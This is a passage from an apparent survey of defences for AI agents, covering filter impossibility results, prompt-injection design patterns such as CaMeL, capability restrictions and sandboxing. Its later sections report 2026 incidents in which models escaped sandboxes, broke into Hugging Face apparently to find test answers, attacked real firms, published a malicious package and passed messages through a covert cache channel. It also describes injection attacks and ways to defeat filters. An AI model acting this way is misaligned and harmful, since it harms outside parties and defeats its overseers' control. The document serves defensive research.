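They distinguish two kinds of off-topic text. The first kind differs from permitted text in both style and subject, such as a film review sent to a gate trained on newsgroup posts. The second looks much the same as permitted text but has a different purpose, which makes it much harder to catch. In the shop, a request for a recipe would be easy to catch, and a question about an order from another shop would be harder.

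A strict gate can reject many permitted texts. An early version of the gate checked whether the features active in a text, and the way they followed one another from layer to layer, had also appeared in permitted texts. It averaged an AUROC of 0.92, where 1 is perfect, over 12 pairs of permitted and off-topic data. But catching 95% of the off-topic texts would have meant rejecting 39% of the permitted ones.

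Unlike Anthropic with biological weapons, the shop can set its filter to block only the obvious cases, because it loses just a little computing time if the filter misses a request for a sorting program.

### Glukhov's argument that meaning is undecidable

David Glukhov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter can reliably judge a model's outputs by their meaning. The argument runs as follows:

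1. A provider wants to forbid some outputs because of what they mean or do, whatever words they contain.
2. A model can write programs, and whether a program is harmful depends on what it does when it runs.
3. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a particular way.
4. So no filter can correctly judge every output.

This rules out a filter that is always right, but not one whose only mistakes are refusing safe outputs, which is how the eBPF verifier is meant to work. The argument also doesn't show how often a filter would be wrong about the outputs real users ask for. It matters little for the shop, because the assistant never needs to write a program. The shop can refuse to send out any code, and recognizing code is usually much easier than predicting what it will do.

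Glukhov and colleagues' other argument would apply even to a filter that classified every output correctly. They assume that the filter checks each output separately, that each is acceptable on its own, and that the user can combine them afterwards. Suppose the shop lets its assistant give suppliers sales figures for any month but wants to keep the annual total secret. A supplier can ask for all twelve months and add them up. A better classifier would not help, because the rule for single answers allows each of the twelve.

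Mullan noted the same problem with Java's permissions. Preventing it means either forbidding some useful pieces or keeping track of what each user has already received. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos for 30 days for safety monitoring, which at least lets it look at several exchanges together. A shop with only a few kinds of permitted answer could work out in advance which combinations would reveal too much, but nobody can do that for open-ended conversation.

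### Ball's argument from cryptography

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. Their main theorem, about filters that read prompts, has three premises:

1. The filter can't see inside the model and has much less computing time than the model. If it were equally powerful, Ball and colleagues ask, why not use it in place of the model?
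2. There are very many innocent prompts, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.
3. Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that somebody can create quickly but that take a fixed, much longer time to solve, however many processors work on them at once.

The best-known puzzle of this kind asks for

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two large prime numbers. As far as anyone knows, a person who has only $n$ must square $r$ again and again, $t$ times in a row, keeping the remainder after division by $n$ each time. The person who chose the primes has a shortcut. A suitable $t$ gives a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't.

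From these premises, Ball and colleagues prove that for any source of innocent prompts, there could be a model and a second source of prompts with harmful instructions locked in such puzzles. The model can solve the puzzles and follow the instructions, but no filter of the kind described can tell these prompts from innocent ones.

They prove a related result for filters that read answers. For any model, there could be another whose harmful answers no efficient filter can tell apart from the first model's, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The result assumes that neither the model nor the filter can look up whether an answer is harmful, as when the harm depends on the eventual consequences of a business plan. Ball and colleagues agree that a filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognize.

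The theorems show only that such filters can't make some possible models safe. The model in the main proof looks for hidden puzzles and solves them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. That is a good reason not to rely on a filter alone, but their broader conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe goes further than what the theorems prove about any particular model. The main theorem also doesn't cover filters that use the model's internal state, such as the probe in Anthropic's 2026 system.

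The second premise may not hold for a narrow task. Suppose the shop accepts only an eight-digit order number and one of five actions from a menu. That allows 500 million possible requests, so each request can carry at most $\log_2(5 \times 10^8)$, or about 29, bits of hidden information. A single request couldn't contain a secure puzzle, because the puzzle's number $n$ normally takes up 2,000 bits or more. The shop wouldn't need a classifier either, since ordinary code can check the order number and the action.

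If customers can write whatever they like, there are again very many innocent prompts and the premise holds. The shop could have a program reduce each message to an order number and an action before anything else acts on it. Ball and colleagues prove that filters that rewrite prompts can fail too, but only if a hidden mark in the text survives the rewriting. Very little of a customer's wording would survive this reduction. The program would probably have to be a language model, because customers describe their problems in so many ways. A misleading message could still make that model pick the wrong order or action, but ordinary code could check the result and reject any action outside the five on the menu.

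## Limiting what the model's output can do

A short menu of actions limits the harm a misled model can do in the shop. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, apply this idea to agents in general. They assume that attackers will sometimes mislead the model, so they require that once it has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any harmful action. They doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with today's kind of model, so each of their six patterns gives up some generality.

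### Choosing from a list and planning in advance

The strictest pattern is the action selector. The model translates a request into one of several predefined actions and never sees the result, so an instruction hidden in the result can't reach it. For instance, a customer who asks about a parcel gets a link to the order. The customer's own message can still mislead the model, but only into choosing a different action from the list. However, a developer has to think of every action beforehand. For an assistant that finds and sorts files, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect the pattern to lose most of the benefit of using a language model.

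An agent can do more if it makes a plan before it reads anything untrusted and sticks to it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The model commits to reading the calendar and then sending one email to John Doe's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a second email or change the address, but it can change what the email says, because the model writes the text after reading the calendar. Plans made of harmless-looking steps can also go wrong. For example, an agent allowed only to search for and move files could still move a private file to a shared drive.

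When an agent has many documents to read, a separate copy of the model can read each one and answer only in a fixed form. An agent collecting this month's invoices, for example, can have each copy answer only yes or no to whether its file is an invoice. Hidden instructions in a file can then at most cause that file to be counted as an invoice, which their author could also have done by writing a fake invoice.

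### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a more general design that splits the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software carries values between them. If the quarantined model finds an email address in a document, the software stores it under a label. The privileged model can then use the label to have the software send a message to that address, without seeing the address itself.

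An attacker therefore can't give the privileged model orders, but can still change the values it uses. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) recounts an example from researchers at Google DeepMind. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Someone who can edit the notes can get the quarantined model to return a different address. The assistant then takes the right steps but sends the document to the attacker.

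### How CaMeL works

The DeepMind researchers, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, designed CaMeL in 2025 to close this gap. It keeps the two models and attaches labels to the data:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program, calling the tools and the quarantined model where the program says so.
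3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from untrusted data counts as untrusted too.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is an ordinary Python function. The policy examines the tool, the inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

Willison gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about a meeting. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract an address, and prepares to send the reminder. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted because it came from an email. The policy always allows reading the latest email, but allows sending only to a trusted recipient. If Bob's address is on the user's trusted list, the reminder goes out, and otherwise the software can ask the user. The check works even if neither model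 recognizes an attack.

### What CaMeL costs and how well it protects

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL with five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks solved by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing it. The researchers had to describe each tool's output format to get reasonable results. They ran CaMeL without data policies, so the loss comes from the fixed program alone, and strict policies might add to it.

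In a separate test, they made 949 prompt injection attempts against each model. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, also protects messages between agents. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
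| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every successful attack on ordinary CaMeL happened as text passed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent handled the database text as data, but then pasted its summary into a message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request and wrote a program that also sent the email. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. This separation lowered performance on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points.

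GPT-5.5's perfect score without any protection is weaker evidence than it looks. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt to their target have succeeded against every leading model in a large test.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces CaMeL's original single-agent results on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection with simulated banking, office, Slack and travel tasks. With CaMeL, OpenAI's o4-mini completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of the tasks in each area, and one of 949 attacks succeeded. No attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it completed only about half the tasks in three areas and 1.4% of those in travel, or roughly 45% overall. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro without CaMeL and with no attacks, and it completed 78.4% of AgentDojo's tasks. Different teams produced the two overall figures for Gemini, probably under different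 conditions, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much CaMeL reduces task completion.

CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent.

### What the labels and policies miss

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyzes the two-model design formally. An injection can't add a tool call, but it can make the quarantined model give a wrong answer, which the program then uses. Labels that follow only the data can also miss a leak. Suppose a program asks the quarantined model whether some confidential notes mention a merger, then sends an outsider one of two fixed greetings depending on the answer. Neither greeting contains text from the notes, so neither carries their label, but an outsider who knows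 the program learns the answer from the greeting. Lampson's service could leak information through its bill in a similar way.

CaMeL applies its policies to one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a policy can't naturally express a rule about the whole run, such as requiring that every incident ticket eventually be resolved or passed on to specialists. The paper's extension checks the program against such rules before any tool runs. If the program could break a rule, the privileged model gets a description of how and tries to repair the program.

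Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, which few people managed to do for Java's Security Manager. Asking the user to approve every doubtful call is a poor substitute. Willison worries that people who have to approve too many actions will start approving everything.

### Withholding functions the task doesn't need

A simpler safeguard is to give an agent only the functions its job requires. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) enforces this with seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. Machine-checked proofs show that, in certain configurations, a program on seL4 can change only what its capabilities allow. This is close to what Anderson wanted from a reference monitor. Each agent and each tool runs in its own compartment, and an agent can call a function only if it was given a capability for it before the system started.

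Alhindi ran AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks with GPT-4o mini. Attacks succeeded in 48% of cases when the agent was given every function, and in 7% when it was given only the functions each task needed. The kernel blocked all 2,095 calls that the misled model attempted to functions it hadn't been given.

Without attacks, the agent completed 58% of tasks with the restrictions and 68% without them. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks the test could easily have missed a real drop in completion. The restrictions were unusually well chosen because they came from the benchmark's own solutions. A developer who has to choose functions before seeing the task would probably allow more of them. Alhindi did not measure speed, and the prototype ran on an emulated machine in a configuration that seL4's proofs don't cover.

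Restricting each agent separately doesn't control what agents tell one another. Alhindi built a team of five agents to pay a firm's suppliers. The agent that read email could not make payments. The test email contained a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. In 40 runs, the note reached the coordinating agent 23 times, and that agent changed the account seven times.

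Replacing the email agent with an ordinary program solved this. The program extracted four fields from each invoice (its number, the order number, the total and the supplier) and discarded everything else. In another 40 runs, the note didn't reach any agent. This works only if no agent needs the original text, so it wouldn't help an agent that has to summarize a customer's complaint.

### Taking permissions back

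A coding agent may need a file for ten minutes but keep access to it for the whole job. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents Portico, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and withdraws permissions when their purpose has ended. A written contract for each task lists the files available at the start, those the agent may request later, and those it may never access.

In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and make the corresponding change in a second. It requests the second file, and Portico issues temporary capabilities to read and edit it. Portico revokes these capabilities when the tests pass. The agent can't keep its access by claiming that it still needs the file, because Portico decides based on events it can observe, such as test results.

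In ten trials, Portico refused every attempt to reread a file after the permission had ended. The same system without the ability to cancel permissions allowed all ten. Another test put tempting but forbidden resources within the agents' reach. Agents using a fixed allowlist of tools broke the rules in 82% of runs, while agents using Portico never did.

Agents with temporary permissions completed fewer ordinary coding tasks than agents with a fixed allowlist, succeeding in 161 of 185 runs (87%) compared with 180 of 185 (97%). Agents limited to their starting permissions succeeded in only 21% of runs. Some of the failures under temporary permissions came from contracts that were too narrow. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long it takes to write a contract, which could matter more than the failed runs if every task needs a new one.

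Some agents also write their own new tools while they work. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which a new tool gives an agent more things to request but no further authority over existing files or services. Even a person's approval can't make up for a missing capability. Zhang's tests recorded no unauthorized effects and no wrongful refusals, each out of 119, but they were designed for this system. The system can't stop a trusted recipient from passing data on.

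### Checking a program before it runs

LACUNA lets a developer leave a gap in a program, called a typed hole, and state what type of value belongs there. When the program reaches the hole, a model writes code to fill it, and the Scala compiler checks that code before it runs.

Suppose a program stores a balance of 100 and asks the model to subtract 50 and return the result as a whole number. The model writes code that subtracts 50 but returns a sentence. The compiler rejects the code before it runs, so the balance stays at 100. In ordinary Python, the subtraction would happen before anyone noticed the mistake. With an additional setting, the compiler also checks capabilities, so the model's code can open a file only if the surrounding program has given it access, and it can't keep that access for later.

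On 392 simulated customer-service tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% through LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues call these results on par, which seems generous. The model often had to retry because the compiler rejected 22.4% of the code it wrote for the retail tasks. On telecom tasks, the compiler rejected 89% of a weaker model's code.

LACUNA let through seven of 949 AgentDojo attacks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with o4-mini. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that "well-typed is not correct". For example, a hole that must be filled with a whole number rejects a sentence but accepts the wrong number.

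### When a permitted action serves the wrong party

Norm Hardy described the confused deputy problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler that overwrote a billing file. Capabilities solve the problem in that example, but they don't automatically solve it for an agent that pays bills.

About half of the attacks that still succeeded against Alhindi's restricted agents used the function for sending money. The agent needed this function to pay a bill, and the attacker only had to change the recipient. A narrower capability that could pay only one known supplier would have prevented this. But someone would have to know the supplier in advance, and the agent could still pay a false invoice from that supplier.

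An agent with too broad a permission can also become a confused deputy when it reads rather than pays. Alhindi recounts an attack on an agent that worked with GitHub, a service for storing code. While reading comments on a public project, the agent found one with instructions to copy private code into a public proposal. It was able to follow them because its access token covered all of its user's projects. This is another example of ambient authority, because nobody had chosen to use the token's power over private code for a job about a public project.

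In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses the term "authority laundering" for the general failure in which text that should serve only as evidence ends up authorizing an action. An agent can reasonably use the log of a failed software test to identify the faulty file, but the log shouldn't authorize the agent to run a command on a live database. Santos-Grueiro's system therefore checks the authority for each important input to a call, for the exact change the call would make, and for making the call at all.

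The system let no unauthorized action through in 400 coding runs, and agents completed the task safely in 231 of them. In the other runs, the software could not parse the model's output (73), the proposed change was unauthorized (61), or the agent took authorized actions but did not complete the task (35). Such checks still depend on somebody having written the right rule, because software can check whether a payment follows a policy but not whether the policy is wise.

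### A refund function for the shop

The shop can protect its money by giving its assistant a single function for refunds. The model supplies an order number and an amount, but the function takes the customer's identity from the website's login, so the model can't set it. Ordinary code then checks that the order belongs to that customer and that refunds on it total no more than 50 dollars or the price paid, whichever is lower. The function returns money only to the card that paid for the order.

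| What the model outputs | What happens |
|---|---|
| A refund of 5,000 dollars | The code refuses because the limit is 50 dollars |
| A refund of 40 dollars on a stranger's order | The code refuses because the customer doesn't own the order |
| A refund of 40 dollars to a different card | The function has no input for a card, so the model can't request this |
| A hundred refunds of 50 dollars on one order | The code pays at most one because it counts earlier refunds |
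| A refund of 40 dollars for a parcel that arrived on time | The code pays, unless it also checks the delivery record |
| A reply containing a sorting program | The customer receives the program |

A 5,000-dollar refund is now impossible whatever the model writes, provided the code is correct and the assistant has no other route to the payment system. But a hundred small refunds are easy to overlook. If the code checked only the size of each refund, a customer could collect the 5,000 dollars in amounts under the limit, much as Glukhov's supplier could add up twelve monthly sales figures.

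The example of the parcel that arrived on time is a small case of the confused deputy problem. A customer with a convincing story persuades the assistant to use its authority for the wrong person's benefit. The shop could require proof from the delivery company, or accept an occasional loss of 50 dollars, as it might with human staff.

The refund function has no effect on the sorting program. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a similar chatbot for a furniture retailer and suggest putting a topic classifier in front of it. But a classifier that labels each message as a whole can miss a request for help with a programming assignment when the same message asks about a sofa. Free-text replies can also leak data. If an attacker tricks a customer into pasting in a malicious prompt, the chatbot may put the customer's details into an image's address, and the browser sends them to the attacker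 when it loads the image.

### Fixed replies and restricted formats

The shop could write all the replies in advance and let the model only choose among them, while ordinary code fills in dates and amounts from the order record. With 32 replies to choose from, each choice carries at most $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits. Spelling out a 400-character program, at 8 bits per character, would take 640 replies, and the customer would first have to persuade the model to encode the program in its choices. Fixed replies would also keep the assistant from promising a refund that the shop won't pay, or from inserting the address of an attacker's image.

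In exchange, the shop gives up most of what a language model does well. A customer whose sofa arrived in the wrong colour and with a leg missing may find that none of the 32 replies fits. Staff would need to take over such conversations, and a list long enough to cover them would be hard to maintain.

A restricted format helps only to the extent that each of its fields is restricted. A reply containing only an order number, a yes or no, and a category from a short list has no room for a program. But if the format also allows a message of up to 500 characters, a program can fit in the message. Similarly, in LACUNA, a hole for a whole number tightly limits what can fill it, but a hole for text accepts any text.

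Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a compromise they call context minimization. In the shop, one call to the model would turn the customer's message into an order number and an action. Ordinary code would look up the order, and a second call would write the reply from the order record without seeing the customer's message. The second call could phrase its reply freely, but if the customer had asked for a sorting program, it wouldn't see the request. It also couldn't respond to other details the first call left out, such as the parcel being a birthday present, so replies might seem inattentive.

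Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss, but did not measure, how much their patterns reduce usefulness. A shop that would lose only a little computing time to a stray program may reasonably keep its free-text replies, strip links and images from them, and spend most of its effort on the refund function.

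## Running capable agents inside a sandbox

The shop's refund function works because the shop knows in advance what its assistant has to do. A coding agent's job is less predictable. To fix one bug, it may have to install packages, search files and write several programs, and nobody can list all of those actions beforehand. Developers therefore often let such an agent run almost any command inside a sandbox. The sandbox usually includes egress control, which limits the network destinations that a program inside it may contact.

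Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes how the company sandboxes its agents and what has gone wrong. Anthropic considers both how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do (the "blast radius"). Better training has made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. Claude models have escaped a sandbox just to finish a task, so attackers are not the only source of danger.

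### Three kinds of isolation

Anthropic isolates the commands that Claude runs in three ways, depending on the product.

| Product | Where commands run | What they can reach | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, the chat service | A temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Files from the current session | Claude can't work directly on the user's computer |
| Claude Code, the coding agent | The user's machine, in a sandbox that the operating system enforces | Files to read, the project folder to change, and no network by default | The user has to judge requests for exceptions |
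| Claude Cowork, for general office work | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The folders the user has shared | It takes longer to start, and security software can't see inside |

The choice depends partly on who uses the product. Anthropic expects most programmers to understand a command well enough to approve or refuse it, but doesn't expect this of office workers, so it gave Cowork a fixed boundary. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox determines whether each command must run inside it, so a tired user or misleading text can cause a command to run outside the sandbox. In Cowork's first version, no component could make such an exception.

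That version ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent's main program outside, where it can help the user fix the problem. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the code that Claude writes still runs inside the virtual machine, which limits what that code can do. However, the change adds to the software that has to be correct.

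The virtual machine also hid Cowork's activity from the software that companies often use to monitor their computers for signs of an attack. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code didn't have a sandbox at first. It could read files freely, but it had to ask the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Anthropic noticed within weeks that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the 93% figure doesn't prove that users were careless.

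Unlike Java's Security Manager, Claude's sandbox saved its users work. It cut permission requests by 84%, because Claude no longer had to ask before running commands that could affect only the project folder.

Anthropic's data also show that experienced users let Claude act without asking for approval about twice as often as new users do, but interrupt it more often. They watch for the agent going wrong instead of checking each step. Anthropic expects this kind of monitoring to become harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

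Claude Code also has an "auto mode", in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. It catches about 83% of the actions in which Claude goes further than it should. Security researcher Johann Rehberger reports that his attack on auto mode worked 80% of the time (Willison, 2026). In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Rehberger advises people to run unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and to keep passwords and keys out of it.

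### Where Anthropic's sandboxes failed

Anthropic reports that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors were dependable across its products, and that the weakest parts were the ones it had built itself. This is unsurprising, since well-funded attackers had spent years testing the established tools, longer than anyone had tested Anthropic's additions. The finding covers one company's experience up to May 2026, before the KVM flaws became public and showed that the established tools were vulnerable too.

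Three of the failures were in how Claude Code started up. It read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, and those settings could make it run code. A programmer who downloaded a stranger's project to review it could therefore run the stranger's code without agreeing to anything. Anthropic had wrongly assumed that files already on the user's disk were safe to process. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading the settings.

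The most consequential failure was in a proxy, a program that all of Cowork's network traffic had to pass through. The proxy had an allowlist of destinations that included Anthropic's own servers, because Cowork can't work without them. Somebody outside Anthropic discovered that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The proxy let the files through because it checked only the destination.

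### What an allowed destination permits

Anthropic had thought of its allowlist as a list of places Claude could safely contact. It now treats each entry as a "capability grant" that covers every function available at that destination. The servers that run Claude also store files, so permission to use them to run Claude had included permission to store files. Ribbens's Python sandbox had a similar problem, because some of the functions it allowed could do more than he had intended.

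An entry on the list was not quite a capability in Miller and colleagues' sense, because Anthropic's proxy let requests through no matter whose account they used. Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy that passes a request to Anthropic's servers only if the request carries the credential issued for that Cowork session. This proxy has to run inside the virtual machine, because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other programs.

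CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. In its example, a gym's agent could call only part of the booking system, but it could act on anyone's reservation. The shop's refund function avoids this problem by taking the customer's identity from the website's login.

Egress control can also stop some actions that training doesn't prevent. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code what looked like an ordinary list of tasks. One task was to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect, and Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have done the same. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have prevented the leak, by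 blocking the outside address and keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The sandbox was supposed to keep the models off the internet, but they got out through an internal service that they could use to get software packages. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find answers to the test. They also used accounts at other outside services. OpenAI's technical report says that this began on July 8 and that the company detected suspicious activity on July 19.

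Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had attacked real organizations. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a partner. Claude attacked one company because it had the same name as a fictional company in the test. In another incident, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before an automatic scanner removed it about an hour later. The only limit on internet access was the prompt's false statement that there was none, so Claude had no barrier to defeat.

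### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first responded by moving its research workloads into small virtual machines, blocking their outgoing connections and removing the package service. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI also redesigned its network controls so that an agent could not reach the internet by taking over a single component.

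New monitoring programs check the models' internal activity, reasoning and actions, using about 20% as much computing power as the models themselves. If the programs detect a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

A model in training nevertheless reached the internet again in September. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training again. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that month, argues that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it.

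*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI stopped giving its most advanced models internet access during training. The models now practice searching and browsing on saved web pages. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes containers inside small virtual machines, with firewalls around the physical servers.

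OpenAI had its own models attack this arrangement. The findings in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and messages between isolated tasks. One path went through a service that collects performance measurements. The firewall had to let the servers contact this service, but as with Cowork's proxy and the package service, the allowed destination could do more than its users needed. Two agents in separate virtual machines also exchanged messages through the timing of a shared processor cache, a covert channel much like those Lampson described in 1973.

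OpenAI said it had fixed these problems and was monitoring for such messages. According to 虎嗅网, the agents had hints about the method in most of the cache tests, and some critics objected that OpenAI had given them all the tools. Hints are reasonable in a test of whether the barrier can hold, but the results don't show how often a model would find the channel without them.

In November, Kovacs (2026) reported further attempts in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*. An internal model had tried to reach the internet with network code it wrote itself. Later that month, OpenAI said that training now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that an order to stop takes effect within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A stop that fast would have made a large difference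 in September if it had worked.

### Bad engineering or a broken method?

Security specialists disagree about what the July incident proves. Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison, believes that even a freely downloadable model from 2025 could have escaped in a similar way, given suitable software. He thinks people are surprised only because they "assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes".

OpenAI's own timeline supports this view. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. In late June, an alarm led staff to discover that the agents were misusing the package service, but staff decided not to stop the test. In early July, the agents overloaded the service until it failed. OpenAI repaired it, added restrictions and resumed testing on July 7, a day before the escape that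 led to the Hugging Face breach. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) criticizes OpenAI for not also patching a known flaw in the service's operating system.

iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, by a specialist in containers, recommends familiar measures, applied more thoroughly. Developers should give each credential little power, monitor everything and stop running untrusted programs on a shared kernel. The post also warns that limited network access quickly becomes full internet access. These measures would probably have made the July incident much less serious. Patching known flaws would not have been enough, though, because the agents also found flaws that nobody had reported.

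The strongest evidence against ordinary sandboxes comes from an experiment, apparently the one that Antipov described. In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), a tester at that security company asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to break out of the kind of virtual machine the tester normally used as a sandbox. The tester made the task harder after each success:

1. On the original machine, the agent used a recently published flaw. This crashed the host without giving the agent control of it, but Trail of Bits counts it as an escape.
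2. After the tester installed the available updates, the agent escaped by using flaws that the software's developers had fixed but that the tester's version of Linux still contained.
3. After the tester rebuilt the virtual machine software from its latest source code, the agent worked for about 12 hours and escaped again, this time partly through flaws that nobody had known about.

The agent also crashed a machine running Firecracker but did not escape from it. Trail of Bits concludes that people can no longer rely on an ordinary virtual machine to contain such an agent. It recommends sandboxes with as few features as possible, least privilege, monitoring, time limits and a fresh environment for each use. The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted these findings under the words "It won't work" in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026).

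Some of Schneier's readers replied that the tester had used the wrong tool, because engineers designed virtual machines to share a computer among trusted systems, not to confine hostile ones. That may have been the original purpose, but cloud companies now rely on virtual machines to keep strangers' programs apart. One reader also passed on a comment from a maintainer of QEMU, the software that imitated the machine's devices. The maintainer thought QEMU should drop a feature that contained one of the flaws and that only very old versions of Windows needed. This supports Trail of Bits' advice to remove unnecessary features.

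Other readers objected that a sandbox with network access isn't really a sandbox. This is a real limit of the experiment. The agent started outside the virtual machine, could look up research and code, and had a person to restart the host after crashes. Some of the host's processor protections were also switched off. An agent locked inside without a connection would have had a harder time, although it could still have looked for new flaws in any source code it had. But as another reader pointed out, agents often need credentials, network access or fresh data to do useful work. OpenAI could replace the internet with saved pages for training, but an agent that books flights has to contact the airline.

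A model can only exploit flaws that exist, so developers can use similar models to find and fix them first, as Wasmtime's developers did. But neither they nor OpenAI can know how many flaws remain, and each change to a system may add more. The evidence supports both Ptacek's diagnosis of the July incident and Trail of Bits' warning about ordinary virtual machines. A smaller, closely monitored sandbox is clearly better, but whoever runs it has to keep testing and repairing it.

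### Why the models tried to escape

Better sandboxes don't explain why the models kept trying to get out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem and later as a result of models using unacceptable strategies on hard tasks. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thinks OpenAI treats the problem as more ordinary than it is.

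OpenAI later found that models' tendency to attack the test's infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. That reduction is valuable, but a company that runs millions of tests could still see many attacks.

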